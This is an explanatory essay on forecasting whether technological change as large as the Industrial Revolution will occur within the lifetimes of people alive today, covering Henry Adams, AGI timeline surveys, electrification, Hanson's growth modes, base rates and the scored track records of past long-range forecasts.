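# Forecasting society-shaking technological change within the lifetimes of people alive today

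## What counts as society-shaking change, and whose lifetimes are meant?

Society-shaking technological change alters how most people live and work as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whichever technology causes it. Historians, economists and professional forecasters have all tried to estimate whether such a change will happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. Their estimates depend on judgments about where technology is heading, which are uncertain decades ahead.

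The American historian Henry Adams made an early numerical forecast of technological change in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He used coal to measure progress, and roughly estimated that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveler in 1905 could cross the ocean with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. Adams then used trend extrapolation, which means carrying a measured rate of change forward in time. He expected Americans in 2000 to have "unlimited power" at their command, but did not name a machine that would supply it, writing only of "new forces yet undetermined".

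Five years later he worked out dates by a different method. In an essay of January 1909, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams divided history into phases of thought and assumed that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length. A "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so an electric phase would end in 1917. A final "ethereal" phase of about 4 years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted 400 years, the next two phases would take about 20 and 4.5 years, and the end would fall in about 2025. Adams called this difference of about a century negligible. It may be, compared with the 90,000 years he had assigned to the phase before 1600, but it is longer than most human lives. He allowed that either an indefinitely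 long standstill or human control of cosmic forces might follow.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, retell this forecast with 2025 as its outer date. They count Adams among the forerunners of the "singularity", the idea that technological progress will speed up until its curve is almost vertical. Adams deserves little credit for how accurate the date seems to readers in the 2020s, because it came from a variant of his calculation and the main version gave 1921. He had also chosen the rule of squares for convenience, remarking in 1904 that any other formula would do as well. His forecast is more useful as an example of one that is both broad and vague. It was broad because many different outcomes would satisfy it, since coal, electricity or the newly discovered radium might each have supplied the power. It was also vague, because his wording does not settle which outcomes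 would have made it true, so nobody can check whether thought reached its limit in 1921 or 2025.

### How large a change

The simplest remedy is to compare a future change with a past one. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative" artificial intelligence as AI that would cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, lists this among the definitions that forecasters now use. The comparison fits any technology, and few people would dispute that those two revolutions were large enough. But it has no unit of measurement, so two careful observers could live through the same thirty years and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

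Economic growth offers one way to measure society-shaking change. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often turn Karnofsky's comparison into a number, a tenfold acceleration in growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent it doubles in under three. Statisticians could detect such a jump without any argument about its historical importance. But the test is very strict. Karnofsky observes in Cold Takes' *most important century* essays that growth has been fairly steady over the last few generations, though it accelerated over the longer run of history. Nothing that spread during those generations, including the internet, would therefore pass. The test could also miss an upheaval that destroyed wealth, or that changed how people live in ways national accounts record poorly.

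In his book *On the Edge*, the statistician and writer Nate Silver grades inventions on a Technological Richter Scale. As on the earthquake scale, each level stands for ten times the force of the level below, and stronger events are rarer. Level 6 inventions are about ten times as common as level 7 inventions. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Silver's descriptions of the levels, of which the top four matter here.

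| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruption throughout society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
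| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

The scale is less exact than it looks, because Silver places inventions by judgment. Mowshowitz disputes several of the placings. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, somewhere in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz polled his readers, who ranked the blockchain well below various level 6 inventions, and he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also thinks credit cards deserve more than a low 7. These disagreements are large, since each level represents a factor of ten. The scale is still useful because it gives people a common set of examples to argue from, and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) to ask experts how far AI will reach.

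Silver's scale ranks single inventions, so the Industrial Revolution, which was a bundle of them, doesn't fit on it neatly. Level 9 seems the safest match, since Silver puts agriculture there and Karnofsky's definition pairs the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Level 8 is harder to classify because it includes both electricity and the internet. Electricity arguably changed how most people live and work as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but another internet probably would not. A forecast of "level 8 or above" therefore includes some futures that don't count as society-shaking.

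### Invention, use and upheaval

A threshold sets the size of the change but leaves open which moment a forecaster is trying to date. Sarma and colleagues blame much of the apparent disagreement about AI on confusion over this. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. Both differ from when transformation starts, which is when the technology begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor before 2045 may therefore both be right.

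Electric power shows how far apart these events can be. Adams dated the arrival of the dynamo, the machine that turns motion into electric current, to about 1870. He saw dynamos on display at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, anticipated "infinite costless energy within a generation". The capability existed by then, and he was right that it mattered. But Sarma and colleagues, drawing on economic historians, report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Someone who correctly predicted when factories would adopt electricity, but assumed that the gains would follow at once, could have been wrong by as much as four decades, or about half a lifetime.

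That lag is not inevitable. Software needs no new factory buildings, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a dynamo, might help deploy itself. They conclude that the three events are worth distinguishing even if the historical gaps between them do not hold for AI. Rapid adoption is evidence of deployment but not necessarily of social change, since 100 million people can use a product while their work and households stay much the same.

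### Whose lifetime

"In our lifetimes" means a different deadline for each person. The lifetime window runs from now until a given person dies or, in its widest sense, until everyone alive today has died.

About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to IPS's *Population Age Structures of Countries* (2026), and their median age is 31.1 years, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. Someone now 31 can expect to live to 78.1, according to life tables that GeoRank draws from United Nations data. This is higher than the 2026 world life expectancy at birth, 73.8 years, because that figure includes people who die in childhood. The median person therefore has about 47 years left, so the forecast period ends around 2073.

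The same tables give very different windows for other ages. A child of 10 can expect another 67 years, into the 2090s. A person of 70 can expect between 14 and 15 years, a person of 90 about four and a half, and a person of 100 a little over two. Life expectancy also varies by country. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* gives 86.7 years for a baby born in Monaco and 55.0 for one born in Nigeria, a difference of more than thirty years.

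These are averages, and many people outlive them. At current death rates, about one 30-year-old in five will reach 90, and 1.5 percent will reach 100. The longest life on record is the 122 years that GlobeChart's *Global Life Expectancy* gives for Jeanne Calment of France. If a baby born in 2026 lived that long, the widest window would extend to 2148.

Demographers compute all of these expected ages from one year's death rates, as if those rates would never change. If medicine keeps improving, today's children will live longer than the figures imply, and a technological upheaval might itself lengthen or shorten lives. The figures come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the UN Population Division's current edition, and they are good enough for this purpose. An upheaval in 2050 would fall within the median person's expected lifetime but about a decade after a 70-year-old's expected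 death. A forecast of upheaval "within our lifetimes" that gives no year covers a period of more than a century.

### The forecaster's tools

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70 percent chance that it will happen by a stated date. To forecast when an event will happen, forecasters give a timeline, which spreads probability over many possible years. The median of a timeline is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake the median for a prediction that the event will happen in that year.

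A recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These dates are easy to misread because they apply only if the panel does agree before 2100. A forecaster who held exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, which is 40 percent.

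Such a question needs resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. The institute's rule requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that work. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The panel then decides by vote whether such a system exists. One can object to each of these numbers specifically, which was not possible with Adams's "limit of its possibilities." The wording of the question can also change the answers considerably. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

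Forecasters usually look for a base rate before weighing the details of a case. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. In the life tables, for example, the chance of reaching 90 is 19.5 percent for all the world's 30-year-olds, 25 percent for the women among them and 14 percent for the men. All three figures are correct, but a forecaster still has to decide which class to use for a particular person. For human survival, the classes are huge and the choice changes the estimate modestly. There have been far fewer technological revolutions, so the choice of class affects those forecasts much more.

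Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events they give a 70 percent chance should occur. Good calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can achieve it without being able to tell individual cases apart. For example, one who gave every 30-year-old a 19.5 percent chance of reaching 90 would be well calibrated but have no idea which of them would live that long.

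The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says 0.7 will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 guaranteed by always saying 0.5. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 0.99 for something that never happens scores 0.98.

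In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions under the same resolution criteria, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. A superforecaster has a proven record of high accuracy in such tournaments, built from many questions that resolve within months or a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no comparable record on the arrival of AGI, and that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Organizers cannot calculate a Brier score for a forecast made today about the far end of the median person's window until about 2073.

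## Has technology remade society within a single lifetime before?

Technology has remade society within one lifetime at least once, in the rich countries that adopted electricity and the car between about 1880 and 1950. Farming and the Industrial Revolution, the two main benchmarks for forecasters, both changed society more slowly.

Farming replaced foraging so slowly that few people alive at the time can have noticed a revolution. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, a chapter of the 2023 book *Economic Prehistory*, dates the move to settled farming, and the social changes that followed, to between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. People began to domesticate plants and animals around 9000 BC, but the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimates that farming did not overtake hunting as the main source of world output until about 4900 BC. One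 reason for such a delay is that a technology may have to cross a threshold before it has much effect. The essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* says that early farming made little difference until it could feed a tribe better than hunting and gathering did.

Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution to 1760–1830. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser assesses its effect using six measures of human welfare that go back to 1000 BC: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (as a stand-in for technological power) and the share of people living in democracies. Before industrialization, world life expectancy ranged from about 25 to 30 years. By 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a gain seven times as large as the entire pre-industrial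 range. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000.

These gains came late. Most of Muehlhauser's curves turn upward between 1800 and 1880, and output per person was only $300 in 1850 and $679 in 1900. Judging by world averages, someone who lived from 1760 to 1830 would have seen little of the improvement. Output per person rose tenfold in the twentieth century, which at a steady growth rate is nearly fivefold in 70 years, so the people who lived through the most change were born long after the revolution began.

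Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the change, but he considers this assumption "quite plausibly wrong". He also found no long-run data on happiness or social ties, and he doubts in a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, that happiness improved as much as the other measures. The size of the material change is harder to dispute, because the jump is visible even on a logarithmic scale, which makes steep growth look flatter.

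Electricity spread faster. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that in 1899 electricity lit 3 percent of American homes and drove under 5 percent of factory machinery, and that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Cars spread over the same years. Henry Ford's assembly line made them cheap enough for families, who could then live in suburbs.

Flight and nuclear weapons developed faster still, but they changed fewer lives. Someone who was ten when the Wright brothers flew in 1903 was about 76 at the Moon landing in 1969. Aircraft transformed long journeys and war, but most people's work and homes would have been much the same without them. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. One government could pay for the bomb and use it without asking anyone else to work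 differently. Nuclear power had to compete with existing plants and win over the public, and it still supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

### Why electric motors took forty years

David studied electrification because of a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that the same had once been true of the dynamo, and the history of factory power explains why.

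A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

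American manufacturers first used electric motors around 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. They could remove the shafts only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. This let them put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. Most of the gain came from this new layout, and less from energy savings.

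Factory owners had good reasons to wait. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that scrapping a serviceable steam-era factory did not pay. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper only after 1914–1917. Electric motors' share of factory power then rose quickly, from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labor had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919. In the 1920s it grew by over 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

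David and Wright give the motor only part of the credit. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier, which pushed employers to use labor more efficiently. The two causes are hard to separate because the manuscript records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, leaving economists with little data on individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) describes this gap and tries to fill it with North Carolina records from 1905 to 1926.

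In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David argued that the delay is typical of major technologies because they need new buildings, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits, which usually take decades to put in place. People often see the distant result clearly but miss the obstacles nearby, an error he called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness. Henry Adams made this error when he expected almost free energy within a generation of 1893. Still, the four decades from the first factory motor to the surge of the 1920s fit easily inside a lifetime, since a worker born in 1883 was 46 when that decade ended.

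### Technologies with many uses

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes many further inventions possible. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). It has 24 entries:

- **Before 1000 BC:** domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron
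- **Medieval and early modern:** the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing
- **Late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries:** the steam engine, the factory system, railways, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity
- **Twentieth century and after:** the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology

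Fourteen of the 24 technologies date from the last 250 years or so, which suggests that upheavals have become more frequent, but the list depends heavily on judgment. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships qualify and screws do not, even though almost every machine needs screws. David and Wright suspected that earlier lists of this kind had grown too long, because history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. Other economists recognize only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with less agreement, information technology.

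Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define these technologies by characteristics such as having many uses and no close substitute, and treat their effect on the economy as a separate question. The list's compilers did not intend it as a list of upheavals. Lasers qualify because astronomers, surgeons and supermarkets all depend on them, but they caused no great disruption because they fitted into the existing economy. The same reasoning limits what David's case can prove about delays, since the time a technology takes to have its effect depends on how much people must rebuild around it. Famous inventions also do not always drive the upheavals of their day. Mokyr notes that the book treats steam power as a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution up to 1830.

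### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson looked at total output rather than individual inventions. He used estimates of world production over two million years, mostly by the economic historian Brad DeLong, and asked whether a few periods of steady growth could reproduce those estimates. He called each period a growth mode. Within a mode, output takes a constant time to double.

His preferred version has three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. He combined the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, using the formula (*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*). A high value of *a* means the new mode replaces the old one abruptly, and a value near zero means a long overlap. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which drew workers away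 from farming but also helped farmers. The overlap between farming and industry is so long that industry becomes the larger part only in 2020.

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar in size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the new mode becoming noticeable, output would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson expected the change within a century. He reasoned that a new mode should exist on a small scale before it dominates, and found it suggestive that computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years.

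The forecast rests on only two jumps between modes, or three if one follows Hanson in counting an earlier period when animal brains slowly grew. In his preferred version the three jumps are very similar, which is why the predicted doubling time looks so precise. But he also fitted a simpler version with four modes almost as accurately, and its jumps vary so much that the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Depending on which past mode he used and how he measured its length, his method puts the start of the next mode in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

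Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold, and dated the industrial transition 40 years later than the full data did. He concluded that its dates were less reliable than its growth rates. But growth has since been slower than the method predicted. At the midpoint of a transition, his formula gives the average of the two modes' growth rates, which for 2020 is about 5.5 percent a year, while the world economy has recently grown at around 3 percent.

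Economic growth may not divide into separate modes. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, notes that rapid modern growth could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the earlier trend, though its researchers call their analysis very crude. However, models of smooth acceleration can give impossible results. Hanson's best-fitting curve of that type reached infinite output in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population that became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Hanson cites their result as a warning against taking a model too literally.

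The older data cannot settle the matter, because nobody recorded output in 5000 BC and DeLong had to infer it from rough guesses about population. In the May 2000 version, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of another version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one might come, a wording that suits the evidence better.

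### From the record to a base rate

A simpler approach is to count upheavals and divide by time. Grantham (2008), in *Explaining the industrial transition*, divides world economic history into three steady states separated by two transitions: the domestication of plants and animals, and the invention of engines that turn heat into motion. Two transitions in 10,000 years average one every 5,000 years. If transitions occur randomly at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one during *T* years is 1 − exp(−*T*/*G*), where *G* is the average gap between them. With a 5,000-year gap, the chance during a 70-year life is about 1.4 percent.

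If instead only the last 250 years resemble the present, the gap is 250 years, since they contain one such revolution, and the chance rises to 1 − exp(−70/250), about 24 percent. Other reference classes give a wider range of answers. The last column uses the 47 more years that the median person alive today can expect to live.

| Past cases counted | Number | Average gap | Chance in 70 years | Chance in 47 years |
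|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, last 10,000 years | 2 | 5,000 years | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| All general-purpose technologies since 9000 BC | 24 | 460 years | 14% | 10% |
| The Industrial Revolution, last 250 years | 1 | 250 years | 24% | 17% |
| Steam, electricity and information technology, last 250 years | 3 | 83 years | 57% | 43% |
| All general-purpose technologies, last 250 years | 14 | 18 years | 98% | 93% |

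The arithmetic is the same in every row, so the whole range comes from the choice of cases. The 98 percent is the chance of another technology that meets Lipsey's criteria, which might be no more disruptive than the laser. For a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, only the 1.4 and 24 percent rows count the right kind of event, and both are biased. The long window gives a century of Bronze Age farming the same weight as a century with laboratories and engineers, which probably makes the estimate too low. The short window starts just as a revolution begins, which guarantees one success and pushes the estimate up. A window starting in 1880, after Muehlhauser's curves had turned, would contain no revolutions of that size.

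These estimates are also very uncertain because they rest on so few events. With two events in 10,000 years, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the 70-year figure runs from about 0.2 to 5 percent. With one event in 250 years, it runs from under 1 percent to nearly 80 percent. Both intervals assume a constant rate, but the rate may well have changed. The gap between the farming and industrial revolutions was far shorter than the time humans spent as hunters, which suggests the rate is rising, although some economists argue that growth and invention are now slowing.

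Such a rough figure is still useful to people who distrust every detailed theory of growth. Growth has sped up before, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that this alone justifies giving some probability to its happening again. Forecasters have used similar reasoning to build more elaborate base-rate models for AI. The count makes a probability of zero hard to defend, but near-certainty would require other evidence. It doesn't tell us which technology might be responsible, or anything about those now under development.

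It also gives the chance that a revolution will begin, not the chance of living through its effects. If the effects take 40 years to arrive, as they did with factory motors, someone who lives 70 years will see them only if the revolution begins in the first 30. On the 250-year count, the chance of that is 11 percent instead of 24, unless the next revolution is already under way.

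## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Researchers who have scored long-range technology forecasts report success rates from 14 to 76 percent. They used different forecasts, time horizons, judges and definitions of success, but several found that forecasts about computing and information came true more often than forecasts about other technologies.

### The 100 forecasts of 1967

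In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* after the deadline had passed. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling prediction), with 2 for a good prediction that came true and 3 for "not yet". About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

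About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing costs, which were already falling steadily in 1967. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and some of their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defense.

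A 45 percent success rate could be respectable for forecasts this ambitious, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) concludes that they meant this seriously, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave those even odds, within a factor of five either way, or chances of 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have given the items on the main list chances above 83 percent. If they gave every item a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent.

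### Whether and when

The US Defense Department later paid for a broader check as a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) reports the results for about 300 forecasts. Analysts checked whether, and in which year, each predicted event had happened. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

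Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were the most accurate overall. Forecasts gathered from experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The experts may also have picked likelier events, since the experts and the quantitative methods were not tested on the same questions.

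Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as they were to happen later. This even split probably understates how often forecasters expected things too soon, because it counts only events that have happened. A forecast for 1990 that is still unfulfilled is very late, but it is left out of the comparison. The split is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the common complaint that technology forecasters are always too optimistic.

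New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 continuation of the work with a larger sample. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess. The analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so most of the variation came from chance or from something they had not recorded.

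Carie Mullins, who worked on both rounds, then checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead in a separate study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The forecasts came from 16 well-known documents and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. By the same 30 percent rule, 35 percent of all the forecasts and 37 percent of the technology forecasts succeeded. *The Year 2000* did about as well as the average, with 12 of its 32 forecasts succeeding.

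Success rates again varied by method. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for those based on scenarios and only 16 percent for those based on asking experts. The last figure is weak evidence against experts, because all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. Some of its items were also very hard to interpret. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

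Success rates no longer varied much with the forecast horizon. They were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20. The scoring rule could have hidden a real decline in accuracy, because the allowed error grew with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year one.

### Military forecasts and the Delphi surveys

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts of ground warfare around 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit where a technology had only some of the predicted features. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications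 averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50.

The four studies used quite different tests.

| Study | Forecasts checked | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight experts | 45% |
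| Fye and colleagues | About 300, all horizons | Over 10 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that an unmanned scout vehicle would exist in 2020, and a working one appeared in 2005. Under the 30 percent rule, the forecast fails because the window opens in mid-2012, but Kott and Perconti would count it as entirely true. They also accepted systems that were only in experimental use, anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted them, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. Their scores therefore measure whether a technology had been invented, while many other forecasts are about whether it will be in use.

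Two other choices affect the 0.76. When a source said a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as an unconditional prediction that it would be available, which probably made the forecasters look less accurate. They also excluded statements too vague to assess, such as one about the growing role of information. The sources sometimes contradicted each other. One predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. A collection containing both predictions is nearly certain to include a correct one. Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for NATO's staff college in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting the accuracy at 76 percent or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

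Japan has the longest-running program of this kind. About every five years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked large panels of experts to predict when hundreds of scientific and technical developments will be achieved over the next 30 years or so. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then may revise their own. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy later reviewed the early surveys and judged that roughly two-thirds of the 1971 forecasts had come true at least in part, though well under half had come true in full. As with the military forecasts, the record looks good or mediocre depending on whether partial successes count.

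### The dispute over individual futurists

Most of those forecasts came from institutions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked how well thoughtful individuals had done. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had become famous for their stories, which avoided selecting people known for having been right. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and hired contractors to help grade them. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts every ambiguous case or near miss as a failure.

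| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, ambiguous left out | Share correct, ambiguous as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Heinlein did badly, especially on the predictions that Arb considered difficult, of which he got 1 out of 17 right. Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine". He argued that people often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting long-range predictions right and look foolish mainly because they state them too confidently. On this view, Kahn and Wiener knew something about the future but greatly overestimated how much they knew.

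The software engineer Dan Luu came to a harsher conclusion after taking futurists from a list on Wikipedia and grading their predictions strictly as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, the inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent. Several others were too vague to score. Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. But Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him from memory, which he admits could introduce bias.

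Luu also criticized Karnofsky's arithmetic, arguing that near misses are misses and that leaving them out inflates the forecasters' scores. He is right that it does, but the table shows that counting them as misses lowers the three writers' scores by only three to nine percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between Asimov's 44 percent and Kaku's 3 percent. The choice of people and the choice of statements each explain some of the gap. Arb credited Asimov with a correct prediction for writing that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity. Luu would not have scored this statement at all, since saying that something may happen is true whether or not it does.

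Loose wording also led people to grade the same prediction differently. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a reader objected that Heinlein had made the claim eight years before the first satellite and had been proved right. Arb's data collector replied that the surrounding passage has an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people, which would make the prediction wrong.

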